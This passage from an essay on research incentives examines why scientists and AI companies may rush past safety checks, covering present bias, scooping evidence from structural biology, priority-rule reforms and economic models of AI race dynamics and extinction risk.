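Golman and colleagues describe the closest experiment, by Huck, Szech and Wenner. Participants did tedious tasks for either 1 euro or 10 cents per task, and could find out their rate before starting. About 32 per cent chose not to. They worked as well as people who knew they had the high rate and better than people who knew they had the low one. Many said afterwards that they had not wanted a low rate to discourage them or a high one to put them under pressure. They protected their motivation much as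 Chemarin and Orset's innovator does, but only their own earnings were at stake.

People also avoid information so that they can indulge themselves. In *Strategic self-ignorance*, 58 per cent of participants ignored free information about the calories in a meal, and those at risk ate significantly more as a result. *Strategic Ignorance of Health Risk* (Nordström, Thunström and colleagues, 2018) found that 46 per cent of adults in a Copenhagen experiment did the same. The first study's explanation is that present-biased people want to enjoy the meal without guilt. This may be a better model of a researcher eager to run an experiment this afternoon, because the person who avoids the information also gets the immediate reward.

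Staying ignorant can be hard when the answer is easy to get. In *Temptation to Consume Information*, Roy-Chowdhury (2023) let participants take a 4-dollar bonus that might reduce a donation to charity. Some of them would be offered the chance to learn the next day whether it had. Almost half ranked their options in a way that showed they expected to be tempted by information they did not want. Those who would pay more to avoid the offer also found it harder to turn down. The information could not affect any later decision, so a team might be more or less tempted to look at a safety result.

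In an experiment that Golman and colleagues also recount, Schulz-Hardt and co-authors asked managers from German firms to decide whether an imaginary company should relocate, then put them in groups of five, which could request further arguments. Every group asked for more arguments supporting its majority's view than opposing it, and the imbalance was greatest when all five agreed. However, reading the arguments took some effort, and people who dislike being wrong would behave the same way without any present bias.

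Cases from real organisations are harder still to interpret. British factory inspectors warned about asbestos in 1898, and the industry dismissed their reports as too imprecise. It may have believed this, like the innovator who ignores an inaccurate test, or it may have said so to protect its profits. *Innovation, information, lobby and tort law under uncertainty* (Jacob and Orset, 2024) cites Monsanto and Servier as firms that concealed unfavourable results. A firm must know a result to conceal it, so these are not cases of ignorance.

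Avoiding legal liability is another plausible motive for not testing. Golman and colleagues point out that the law often holds people responsible for negligence only if they knew of a danger or could reasonably have been expected to know. Even a patient firm may therefore avoid a test so that it can later deny that it knew of the danger. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou shows that wilful blindness can spread through an organisation without any present bias when it increases the risks that others bear. A company that shortens its tests before releasing an AI model may simply be racing a competitor.

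A team may also skip a test through ordinary procrastination. Christensen and Murooka (2019) show in *Procrastination and Learning about Self-Control* that people with inconsistent preferences may put off learning something useful about themselves. Unlike a procrastinating team, a team that fears the result would try to get around a deadline.

No study appears to show a laboratory or firm refusing a safety test because it feared that a bad result would make it too cautious later. A convincing study would offer the test free, with no delay or legal consequences, and vary when the team receives the salvage value. If the salvage value of 60 in the example arrived at the same time as the 100, the later self would continue after a bad result, because 0.7 × 80 = 56 is more than 0.7 × 60 = 42. The earlier self would then have no reason to refuse the test, so a team that still refused would have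 some other motive.

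## Publication priority and career rewards

A team may skip a safety test, even if it would welcome the result, for fear of being scooped (having a rival publish first). This fear can hurry even a perfectly patient researcher. It can also combine with present bias, so that someone who would resist either pressure alone gives in to both.

### The priority rule

By a custom called the priority rule, whoever publishes a scientific result first gets most or all of the credit. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1957 that this credit is the only property scientists keep in their discoveries, because anyone may use a result once it is published. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David took up the idea in 1994. Basic discoveries rarely earn money directly, so credit takes the place of profit, and scientists later turn it into grants, promotions and prizes.

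Merton thought the priority rule encouraged scientists to work hard on important problems and to share their findings, since they could claim a discovery only by publishing it. The philosopher Michael Strevens argued in 2003 that the rule also spreads scientists sensibly across different approaches. A second discovery adds little, so society gains when a newcomer chooses an approach where they might come first over a crowded one. *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (Tiokhin and Derex, 2019) cites models in which, under some conditions, rewarding priority leads to early disclosure and an efficient division of labour.

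The argument from disclosure holds only if earlier publication is better. Publishing a method for making a pathogen more transmissible may itself be the dangerous step, in which case the priority rule loses much of its justification because it speeds up publication. The rule has long had critics even for harmless work. Charles Darwin complained that naming species after their first describers rewarded "hasty and careless work".

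Competition for jobs adds to the pressure. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) cites figures showing that evolutionary biologists hired as junior researchers by the French research agency CNRS had 12.5 publications on average in 2005 and 22 in 2013. The paper also explains how hasty methods can spread without anyone deciding to rush. Laboratories that publish more train more of the students who go on to run their own laboratories with the same methods.

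Short contracts and tenure clocks (fixed periods after which a university either makes a post permanent or ends it) bring forward the rewards of publishing first. A researcher with a year left needs a paper before the next round of applications, and a six-month safety check could lose them the job. Someone with no present bias would also count this as a reason not to wait. Present bias favours only immediate rewards, so a contract that is about to end strengthens its effect mainly through the researcher's immediate feelings, such as relief at having something to show a hiring committee.

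Longer funding seems to reduce researchers' hurry only a little. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked professors at American research universities how they would respond to a hypothetical grant whose size and length varied at random. Longer grants made them less concerned with speed. But changing the size or length by a realistic 15 to 30 per cent shifted the chance that a professor would choose a given strategy by only 1 to 2 percentage points, and had no detectable effect on plans to make research more accurate or reliable.

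### What scooped teams lose

How much the priority rule makes researchers rush depends partly on what they lose if another team publishes first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured this loss in structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require authors to deposit each structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it hidden until about the date of publication, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which teams deposited the same structure before they could see each other's work. These races involved about 5 per cent of all projects.

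Hill and Stein found that teams that came second were 2.6 per cent less likely to publish and nearly 20 per cent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. Their papers also received 21 per cent fewer citations. The second paper still received 44 per cent of the pair's combined citations, whereas a winner-takes-all rule would have given it none. Most of the citation gap came from publishing in less prominent journals, and it fell to 4 per cent once Hill and Stein accounted for the journal.

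Five years after losing a race, scooped scientists were also about 6 per cent less likely to be depositing structures, and their later work received 20 per cent fewer citations. The citation loss was 34 per cent for novices and 16 per cent for veterans, so people at the start of their careers have the most reason to hurry. Better teams might both win races and attract more citations, which would exaggerate the penalty. However, Hill and Stein found that the winner was hard to predict, and they adjusted for observable differences between teams.

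These results cover teams that had already finished their work. Teams that learned of a rival's success after collecting data, but before depositing a structure, took 1.4 years longer to deposit than those scooped later. They used the time to add more structures and analysis of what the protein does, which partly made up for coming second.

Scientists overestimate how likely they are to be scooped and how much it would harm them. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to imagine being scooped after submitting a paper. On average, the biologists put the chance of this at 27 per cent, while the archive's records suggest 3 per cent. They also expected a scooped paper to receive 59 per cent fewer citations, nearly three times the measured penalty. Researchers may therefore cut checks short because they overestimate what they risk by taking longer.

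### Haste and quality in protein research

In a companion paper, *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) examined whether competition lowers the quality of the work. They used facts that scientists would know before starting, such as how many papers already discussed a protein, to predict how many citations its structure would attract. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

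Hill and Stein found that the promising structures were 60 per cent more likely to be in a race. Teams completed them more than two months faster, and the quality of the structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. Quality means how finely the data resolve the molecule and how well the proposed structure fits the data, so it does not depend on anyone's opinion of the paper. The pattern also held when they compared different projects by the same senior scientist.

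The quality gap might arise because promising proteins are harder to work on. Adjusting for molecular size reduced the gap by only a tenth, but size is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore compared ordinary laboratories with structural-genomics groups, which receive public money to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups have less to gain from priority, and only 19 per cent of their structures appear in journal articles, compared with 83 per cent of those from ordinary laboratories.

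Ordinary laboratories spent less time on promising proteins, while structural-genomics groups spent slightly longer on them. Difficulty alone can't explain this difference, because it should have affected both kinds of team in the same way. From the difference, Hill and Stein estimate that competition shortened work on the promising structures by more than four months and lowered their quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

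The comparison is informative but imperfect, because the structural-genomics groups' work was also lower in quality for more promising proteins, though the decline was less steep. Either these groups also care somewhat about priority, or promising proteins are harder to work on in ways that their size does not reflect.

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which 309 structural biologists imagined having preliminary results for a project. Those told that a rival was very unlikely planned to spend 17 months finishing it, compared with 11 months for those told that one was very likely. The second group also scored 3.4 per cent lower on an index of six planned quality checks, with reductions of 5 to 10 per cent for repeating key experiments and running extra ones. Researchers in other fields, from ecology to condensed-matter physics, also planned to finish sooner when they expected a rival.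 Participants reported intentions rather than actual behaviour, and fewer than one in ten of the people invited replied.

Later teams eventually made up about three quarters of the lost quality, but usually had to repeat the experiment from the beginning. Hill and Stein estimate that this has cost between 1.5 and 8.8 billion dollars since 1971. Being able to redo a poor protein structure is the most important difference from catastrophic research, because nobody can recall an escaped pathogen. The study also concerns only competition, because structural-genomics groups differ from other laboratories in their rewards but, as far as anyone knows, not in their present bias.

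### Why competition shortens research

Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti (2017), in *Researcher's Dilemma*, modelled two researchers who each have an idea in private and decide how long to develop it before publishing. Let V(m) be the value of a paper after development time m, and h(m) the chance per unit of time that a rival publishes next, given that none has done so yet. If we ignore ordinary discounting, the researcher should stop when:

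V′(m)/V(m) = h(m)

A researcher should keep working on a paper only while the proportional gain from a little more work exceeds the risk that a rival will publish first in that time. If another week would improve the paper by 2 per cent but there is a 3 per cent chance that a rival will publish during that week, the researcher should submit now.

Present bias also affects the decision whether to submit a paper now or work on it for another week, when the pleasure of submission is immediate. With a beta of 0.95 and no rival, another week has to improve the paper by more than 5 per cent to seem worthwhile. A 3 per cent risk that a rival publishes first raises this threshold to about 8.5 per cent, because 1/(0.95 × 0.97) = 1.085.

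In *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021) simulated a population of scientists. Larger samples made their studies more reliable but took longer to collect, which gave rivals more time to publish. Each generation tended to copy the most successful scientists of the one before. When priority brought large rewards, the population moved towards small samples and unreliable findings. Tiokhin recounts in *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?* that one journal reviewer thought the main results "a bit inevitable given the assumptions of the model".

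In an experiment, Tiokhin and Derex asked 260 students to guess whether yellow or blue was the more common colour in a grid of 25 hidden tiles. Students could uncover one tile per second before guessing. They gained 15 cents for a correct guess and lost 15 cents for a wrong one. Some competed against an earlier player's record and won nothing on any grid that player had already guessed correctly.

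The competing students uncovered 3.7 fewer tiles per grid, and their chance of guessing correctly was 7 percentage points lower. In another version, students had to solve a sum before uncovering each tile, so those competing could have beaten their rivals by working faster. They didn't work measurably faster, and again uncovered fewer tiles. This is evidence against the idea that priority mainly inspires effort, although other experiments have found that competition makes people work harder. In both versions, a wrong guess harmed only the student who made it.

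### Present bias and rivalry together

The standing example, a step worth 100 now with an expected loss of 120 one period later, shows how competition and present bias can combine to cause a rushed decision. A safety check takes one period and reduces the expected loss from 120 to 40. There is a probability q that a rival publishes during the check and takes all the credit, in which case the researcher drops the project. The researcher counts only harm from their own project, and delta is 1. The two choices are worth:

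- **Publish now:** 100 − β × 120
- **Check first:** β × (1 − q) × (100 − 40)

A patient researcher, with a beta of 1, values publishing now at −20 and checking at 60(1 − q). The value of checking never falls below zero, so this researcher always checks, however strong the competition. A researcher with a beta of 0.7 values publishing now at 16 and checking at 42(1 − q), and so checks if there is no rival but rushes once q passes 62 per cent. In this example, it takes both present bias and competition to cause the rush.

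Competition alone can make a patient researcher rush if publishing without the check is still worthwhile. If the expected loss without a check were 80, publishing now would be worth 20 to such a researcher, who would rush once q passed 67 per cent. Ignoring harm to others has a similar effect, as the table shows for the original losses of 120 and 40.

| Researcher | Publish now | Check first | When the researcher rushes |
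|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, counts the whole loss | −20 | 60(1 − q) | Never |
| Beta 0.7, counts the whole loss | 16 | 42(1 − q) | q above 62% |
| Patient, counts a quarter of the loss | 70 | 90(1 − q) | q above 22% |
| Beta 0.7, counts a quarter of the loss | 79 | 63(1 − q) | Even with no rival |

The threshold of a 62 per cent chance of losing within one period is high, but it would be lower if the check were less useful. If the check reduced the expected loss only to 70, it would be worth 21(1 − q) to the biased researcher, who would rush once q passed 24 per cent. The researcher would then rush at the structural biologists' average guess of 27 per cent, but not at the actual figure of 3 per cent.

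### When a rival reduces haste

Brocas and Carrillo (2001), in *Rush and Procrastination under Hyperbolic Discounting and Interdependent Activities*, find that competition for a single project can make present-biased people less likely to rush. This seems to contradict this example, but they define rushing more narrowly, counting a step only if it looks like a loss even on the day it is taken.

Their reasoning builds on the single-person model of rush. In the earlier example, the expected loss was 90 in a good month and 150 in a bad one. A researcher who did not trust later selves acted even in a bad month, because acting was worth −5 and waiting was worth −14. If a rival may take the project this month with probability q, waiting is worth −14(1 − q), so the researcher prefers to wait and let the rival take it once q passes 64 per cent.

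Rivalry has the opposite effect on people who trust themselves to be patient. If the expected loss this month is 140, acting now is worth 100 − 0.7 × 140 = 2. Waiting for a good month is worth 7 without a rival and 7(1 − q) with one, so a researcher with a rival acts now if q is above 71 per cent. Brocas and Carrillo therefore find that people who compete are less likely to act at a loss, and also less likely to hold out for the best opportunities.

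The two results differ because of what the researcher expects from waiting. In the example with the safety check, waiting would lead to a worthwhile project that a rival could take away, whereas in the other case it would lead to a later mistake that a rival may prevent. The second case requires a researcher who foresees their own present bias, while the safety-check example applies to naive and sophisticated researchers alike.

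Brocas and Carrillo also assume that people bear no cost when a rival acts. This may be reasonable for their example of two politicians who each want a public building in their own district, but it is much less reasonable for a pandemic, which would harm people whichever laboratory caused it. If the rival's experiment has an expected loss of 120 and the researcher counts that loss, waiting in the bad month is worth −14(1 − q) − 84q. This is worse than the −5 from acting for any q, so the researcher no longer waits.

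Even a patient researcher can be led to hurry if they count the harm a rival would cause. Suppose the rival in the safety check example would publish without checking. To a researcher with a beta of 1, checking is then worth 60(1 − q) − 120q, which falls below −20 once q passes 44 per cent. The researcher rushes because the world will bear the danger either way and they prefer to get the credit. This assumes that publishing first stops the rival. In protein research it often would not, since Hill and Stein found that 85 per cent of scooped projects still led to a publication.

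People can act more hastily when their projects are linked. In Brocas and Carrillo's model, the second person to finish receives an extra benefit immediately, because the first project is already in place. Suppose the months are the same as before and this extra benefit is 50. In a bad month, acting is worth 150 − 0.7 × 150 = 45, while waiting for a good month is worth 0.7 × (150 − 90) = 42, so the second researcher acts in the bad month. The extra 50 tempts the first researcher less because they must wait for it.

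In *Race to the bottom*, a policy brief on their research, Hill and Stein suggest funding collaborative work as one way to reduce racing. Collaboration removes the fear of being scooped, but the last laboratory could still be tempted to hurry if the shared publication brings a large immediate reward.

### Races to build AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, the probability that its AI causes no disaster. More safety slows the work, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if the winner causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much the team minds losing.

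When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's choice is easy to calculate. If the leader chooses safety s, losing is worth (1 − e)s to the second team. Winning with safety s₂ would be worth s₂, so the second team is willing to reduce its own safety as far as (1 − e)s. If the leader is ahead in capability by Δ, it can still win only if es is no greater than Δ. Its safest winning choice is therefore:

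s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. Halving enmity to 0.5 raises safety to 0.6 and reduces the chance of disaster to 40 per cent. With enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader takes every precaution.

In the model, additional teams also increase the danger, partly because the runner-up is then likely to be closer to the leader. More surprisingly, the risk rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to reduce safety. Openness about progress may therefore increase risk, even though openness about safety problems could help everyone.

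The model does not involve present bias, since victory and disaster arrive together and beta would reduce both equally. EA Forum's *AI race* article points out that the model applies to any technology where the first team gets a disproportionate share of the benefits and can save time by relaxing precautions. It fits the present AI industry only roughly, because companies release new AI systems repeatedly and companies in second place still have customers.

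Some evidence suggests that AI companies have shortened safety testing under competitive pressure. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside testers only days to look for dangerous abilities in its newest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. People familiar with the process blamed pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it. METR, an independent evaluator, also described its tests of OpenAI's o3 model that month as relatively short.

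Companies sometimes delay releases for safety reasons. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of a model that anyone could download and run. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed more safety tests and could not take the model back once it was public. Release timing alone does not show how much present bias contributed to a decision. A company could shorten a test because it fears a rival, wants revenue now or has found a faster method.

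### Reforming scientific credit

Nobody appears to have tested changes to how scientists earn credit in research that could cause a catastrophe. The evidence comes from simulations, hypothetical questions and ordinary research, where hasty work does limited harm.

The journals *eLife* and *PLOS Biology* have introduced scoop protection: they will consider a paper even if a rival has recently published the same finding. The editors of *PLOS Biology* said that many of them knew researchers who had published before doing all the necessary controls because they feared a rival would publish first. In the simulation by Tiokhin and colleagues, larger rewards for coming second led scientists to collect larger samples. The simulation can't show whether authors take more care after a journal adopts such a policy.

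In the running example, if a scooped researcher finishes the check and still publishes for a reduced credit of r, coming second is worth 0.7 × (r − 40). This equals the 16 from rushing when r is about 63. Protection that guaranteed at least 63 of the original 100 would therefore be enough for a researcher to check even if they were certain to lose the race.

If credit is proportional to citations, the measured penalty of 21 per cent leaves the loser with 79 per cent of the winner's credit, so structural biologists should already be willing to check. But a researcher who expects a penalty of 59 per cent expects to get only 41 per cent, and rushes once q passes 63 per cent, almost the same threshold as when the loser gets nothing. Telling researchers what scooped teams really lose might therefore reduce haste as much as changing the rules would, and would be much easier to try.

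In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan for a study and agrees to publish the results, whatever they are, before the researchers collect the data. Once the journal has accepted the plan, the researchers can no longer lose the publication to a rival, although the competition may move to the planning stage. Tiokhin and Derex published their own experiment as a registered report.

In the simulation, the extra work of setting up each study also favoured careful researchers. If a small study takes one month and a large one takes five, a scientist can finish five small studies in the time needed for one large one. Adding three months of preparation to each makes the times four and eight months, so the scientist can finish only two small studies in the time needed for one large one. For the same reason, Tiokhin and colleagues warn that faster journal decisions could encourage low-quality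 research. They also found that large rewards for negative results led to smaller samples, because small studies often miss real effects and so produce negative results with little work.

Registered reports are attractive for dangerous research mainly because reviewers could require a safety check before anyone runs the experiment. But the simulation measured only the reliability of findings, so it provides no evidence that reviewers would notice a danger. Guaranteed publication could also give a team a reason to continue after discovering a danger.

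Giving credit for safety work would address present bias more directly. In the running example, an immediate reward of 16 for the check would make checking as attractive as publishing now, even to a researcher certain to be scooped. If the reward came one period later, it would have to be about 23, because 0.7 × 23 is roughly 16. Prompt recognition, such as a separate publication for the completed check, would therefore motivate researchers more than a mention in a promotion case years later.

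Competition for that credit could help too. Brocas and Carrillo find that rivalry can speed up work that takes effort now and brings a benefit later. Consider a safety test that takes effort worth 10 and brings credit worth 20 one period later. With a beta of 0.7, doing the test now is worth 0.7 × 20 − 10 = 4, while doing it next period is worth 0.7 × (20 − 10) = 7, so a researcher who expects to do it then will wait. If there is a probability q that someone else will claim the credit first, waiting is worth 7(1 − q), and the researcher does the test now once q exceeds about 43 per cent.

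Giving researchers credit for safety checks will do little good if reviewers cannot recognise a proper check. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of AI-generated research in which checkers were right 53.7 per cent of the time when they saw only the manuscripts, and 81.5 per cent when they had access to records of how the AI had done the work. Reviewers of a safety check would probably need the laboratory's records too.

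Liu and colleagues also modelled how authors and reviewers influence each other. When papers become easy to produce, overloaded reviewers may judge them superficially, which rewards authors who write for superficial reviewers. In the model, once these habits are established, a small reward for careful reviewing may fail, but a large enough temporary reward can have a lasting effect. The simulations use illustrative numbers, so they do not show how large the reward should be.

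Staged publication would let researchers claim a discovery before releasing it. The Protein Data Bank already records when a team deposits a structure and keeps the details hidden for a time. If journals awarded priority by the date of deposit, a researcher could secure the credit now and finish the check before releasing anything. With a beta of 0.7, the researcher would value this at 100 − 0.7 × 40 = 72, compared with 16 for releasing the result unchecked. This works only if the danger comes from publication. If the experiment itself is dangerous, the team has already taken the risk before it has anything to deposit, and being able to claim priority sooner might lead it to run the experiment earlier.

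A compulsory delay before publication would instead postpone the reward. If every journal held accepted papers for one period, publishing the unchecked result would be worth 0.7 × (100 − 120) = −14 on the day of the decision, and the biased researcher would check first. This works only if the pleasure comes with publication rather than with submission or acceptance. All journals would also need to impose the delay, or authors would choose a faster one. Journals held back two papers on transmissible H5N1 bird flu for several months before publishing them in 2012, but the researchers had finished the experiments before the dispute began, so we can't tell from this episode whether an expected delay would have made them more careful.

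## Telling present bias from other reasons for haste

A laboratory may hurry because it is present-biased, because it fears a rival, or because it has thought carefully and decided that speed is worth the risk. Each cause needs a different remedy, but outsiders can rarely tell which one applies. Even patient people dealing sensibly with uncertainty can discount the near future steeply or change their minds at the last minute.

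### Discounting that only looks like present bias

People have good reason to discount a promised reward, because the promise may fail. If they know the chance of failure per week and it never changes, they should discount exponentially. In 1998, Sozou showed that they should discount hyperbolically if the chance is constant but unknown. As *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* explains, they should average the exponential curves for all possible failure rates λ, weighting each by its probability f(λ):

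∫ f(λ)e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt)

The average is exactly hyperbolic if f(λ) = (1/k)e^(−λ/k), which makes low failure rates more likely than high ones. The curve flattens because a promise that survives a long delay probably had a low failure rate all along.

If k is 0.5 per week, the person chooses 10 today over 12 next week, because 12 next week is worth only 8 to them today. But they prefer 12 in five weeks to 10 in four. An experimenter who asked about both choices in one sitting would probably diagnose present bias.

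In *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Dasgupta and Maskin (2005) object that this theory cannot explain why people change their minds about a single choice. If four weeks pass without either promise failing, the person has evidence that the failure rate is low. Waiting one more week is now worth about 10.3, so they still prefer the 12. Dasgupta and Maskin expect such a person to become, if anything, more willing to wait.

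Comparing two choices on one date tests something different from asking about the same choice on two dates. *Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) reports experiments that separated the two. At least half of the participants were consistent over time, and about half of the rest showed no present bias when they compared choices on a single date.

Dasgupta and Maskin's theory produces a change of mind in their example of a blackbird that can watch only one of two bushes. Suppose raspberries worth 10 will probably ripen on day 4 and blackberries worth 12 on day 8. At the start, each bush has a 10 per cent chance of ripening on any given earlier day, and crows have a 10 per cent chance each day of eating the fruit. The blackberries then have an expected value of 7.2 and the raspberries 7.0, so the bird watches the blackberries. If nothing has ripened after three days, the raspberries' expected value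 is 9.0 and the blackberries' only 8.3, because much of the blackberries' initial value came from the chance that they would ripen early. The bird gains by switching, so it would not want to prevent itself from switching.

A laboratory waiting for safer equipment that might arrive early could reasonably change its mind in the same way. The theory works less well when everyone knows the dates. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution gave animals an urge to switch that helps them on average but misleads them when the timing is certain. In experiments with fixed delays, many pigeons that kept switching to the smaller, earlier reward eventually learned to peck a key that removed that option. So even if the theory explains where present bias comes from, the bias may still be a poor guide to a scheduled experiment.

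Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, show that perfectly patient people can also seem to discount hyperbolically if they see the distant future less clearly. In their model, a person forms a noisy impression s of an event's value and combines it with μ, the average value of similar events:

- **Estimate:** μ + D(t) × (s − μ)
- **Weight on the impression:** D(t) = 1/(1 + αt)

The second line assumes that the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay. Alpha (α) is the variance added per period, divided by the variance of the events themselves. The noisier the person's impression, the more they rely on what is typical.

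Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a driver who sees a distant pothole. Hitting it would be worth −4 and swerving now is worth −2, but most potholes are small, with an average value of −1. If the noise in what the driver sees has nine times the variance of the potholes' true values, the driver's average estimate is −1 + (−4 + 1)/10 = −1.3, so they don't swerve.

A patient person can make the same mistake in the running example, where a step is worth 100 and brings an expected loss of 120 one period later. Suppose that similar events are worth zero on average and α is 0.5. Four periods before the step, the person sees a benefit of about 33 and a loss of about 34, so they refuse. On the day, they see the benefit clearly and count it as 100, but the loss still looks like only 80, so they accept.

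A good track record can make this worse. If past projects were worth +1 on average and α is 0.1, an event truly worth −1 will typically look beneficial when it is more than ten periods away.

These people don't want to restrict their later choices, because they don't see their problem as one of self-control. They resemble naive present-biased people in this respect. Gabaix and Laibson say that better forecasting would help, and cite experiments by Imas and colleagues in which people chose more patiently when they had an extra hour to think about dividing up a task. Their model doesn't explain why some people do pay for commitment, though they note that most will pay little or nothing. It also predicts that people will be more patient when they are experts or when stakes are high. Experience should therefore make a laboratory more patient, but it probably helps less with rare disasters, because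 nobody gets much practice forecasting them.

### The case that speed is worth the risk

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster economic growth. He supposes that advanced AI raises consumption by g = 10 per cent a year while it runs, but has a constant yearly probability h of killing everyone. Society chooses how long to run it, and to keep the model simple, all the growth and danger arrive at once. Running it for longer is worthwhile while:

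v(c) < g/h

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States today, because people value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000. If h is 1 per cent, society should continue until v(c) reaches 10.

How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, society should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a 1 in 3 risk of extinction. If extra consumption loses value faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 instead of 1), society should run the AI for only 4.5 years and accept a 4 per cent risk. If h is 2 per cent, g/h is only 5, so society should not run the AI at all.

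The discount rate cancels out of this calculation, so even a perfectly patient planner could accept the 1 in 3 risk. But Jones made up the two yearly risks for illustration, and his model has no growth without AI. Houlden (2024) extends the model in *'The AI Dilemma'* to allow for ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year, which in one case shortens the best period for running the AI from 37 years to 15.

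Self-interest can also favour caution. Jones later calculated how much people should spend on reducing the risk. Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* gives Jones's baseline answer as nearly 14,000 dollars per person, or about 16 per cent of an income of 86,000 dollars.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) defends taking much larger risks by counting only people already alive. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, and that AI far more capable than humans could extend this to 1,400 years by curing ageing. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, that is, when x is below about 97 per cent.

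In Bostrom's model, impatience usually favours delaying the launch, because discounting shrinks the value of the extra centuries of life but leaves the danger of dying soon at nearly full weight. With constant death rates and a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the highest risk of catastrophe at which launching is worthwhile falls from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent. The effect can reverse if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer. Beta, the present-bias factor, reduces the value of all later years by the same proportion, so present bias matters only if the launch also brings an immediate reward.

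The 97 per cent figure comes from comparing launching now with never launching. When people can wait for safety research, Bostrom often recommends reaching the necessary capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years, because researchers would learn fastest from the finished system. The argument also depends heavily on excluding future generations, who would lose everything in a catastrophe but little from a delay. Even among people now alive, the young and healthy have reason to wait longer than the old and ill.

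Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that the danger of extinction makes people less patient. A selfish person discounts the future at a rate of roughly m + M, where m is the yearly risk of their own death and M is the yearly risk of human extinction. Someone who cares about their descendants can offset m by having children, but cannot offset M. Raising M by one percentage point therefore raises the discount rate by about the same amount, which makes prevention seem less worthwhile.

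With a stable population and no other discounting, the whole future is worth 1/M years of present wellbeing. Cutting M permanently from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent adds 100 years' worth, but cutting it from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent adds only 17. Still, 17 years of everyone's wellbeing would justify enormous spending, so this effect alone can hardly explain why people neglect prevention. The calculation also applies only if the danger lasts forever. If the danger would be over in a decade, humanity could expect a long future after surviving it. Growiec and Prettner leave present bias out of their model.

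Faster progress might make catastrophe less likely. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) begin by assuming that the risk each year depends on the level of technology. Suppose humanity must pass through a stage with a yearly risk of 1 per cent before reaching safety. If the stage lasts 50 years, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39 per cent. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the chance falls to 22 per cent. Richer societies are also willing to give up more consumption for safety, which strengthens the argument for speed if governments respond well.

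The argument holds only if the danger eventually falls towards zero and protective technologies speed up along with dangerous ones, and these are demanding conditions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, so faster technological progress turns a survivable future into certain catastrophe. They also consider risks from developing a technology rather than from having it. If each experiment has a fixed risk, running all of them sooner leaves the total risk unchanged.

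A single dangerous experiment is usually closer to this last case. Running it this year instead of next does not lower a 1 in 1,000 risk, and skipping a safety check to save time raises it. The general case for faster growth therefore gives little support to a laboratory that wants to publish before finishing its checks.

### When the harm falls on others

Pitsuwan's *Intergenerational Experimentation and Catastrophic Risk* (2022) models generations of people who are consistent over time. Each generation lives for two periods, first young and then old. The young decide whether to use a risky technology that gives them a private benefit. If the technology is dangerous, it may also cause a catastrophe that harms everyone alive.

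Suppose each use of a technology gives the young a benefit of 0.2 and the old nothing, and a catastrophe would do damage of 1 to each generation. There is a 30 per cent chance that the technology is dangerous, in which case each use has a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The expected damage from using it once is therefore 0.15 to each generation. On balance, the young can expect to gain 0.05 and the old to lose 0.15, so the two generations together lose 0.1, before counting the value of anything they learn.

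If today's young use the technology and no catastrophe follows, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 30 to about 18 per cent, and the next generation is more likely to use it. Today's young will be old by then, which gives them a reason not to encourage that use by going first. They also have a reason to take the benefit before anyone else does. Pitsuwan finds that there may be too much experimentation or too little, depending on what each generation expects of the next. His model does not show how often shared harm leads to haste.

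Present bias may also matter less when people weigh their own gain against someone else's loss. Kölle and Wenner found no evidence that people's generosity in such choices changed as the date approached. People's present bias about their own rewards also did not predict their present bias in choices involving others. A scientist who puts off their own chores might therefore treat the danger to strangers the same way months ahead as on the day.

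Even people who count the whole loss can act too soon when any one of them can act for everybody. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several laboratories could each publish the same dangerous result. Publication is worth 100 to the world, and the true expected loss is 120. Each laboratory's estimate of the loss has an independent error with a standard deviation of 20, so each has a 16 per cent chance of putting the loss below 100 and publishing. With ten laboratories, the chance that at least one publishes is 82 per cent. The outcome depends on the most optimistic laboratory, even though the laboratories are not biased on average.

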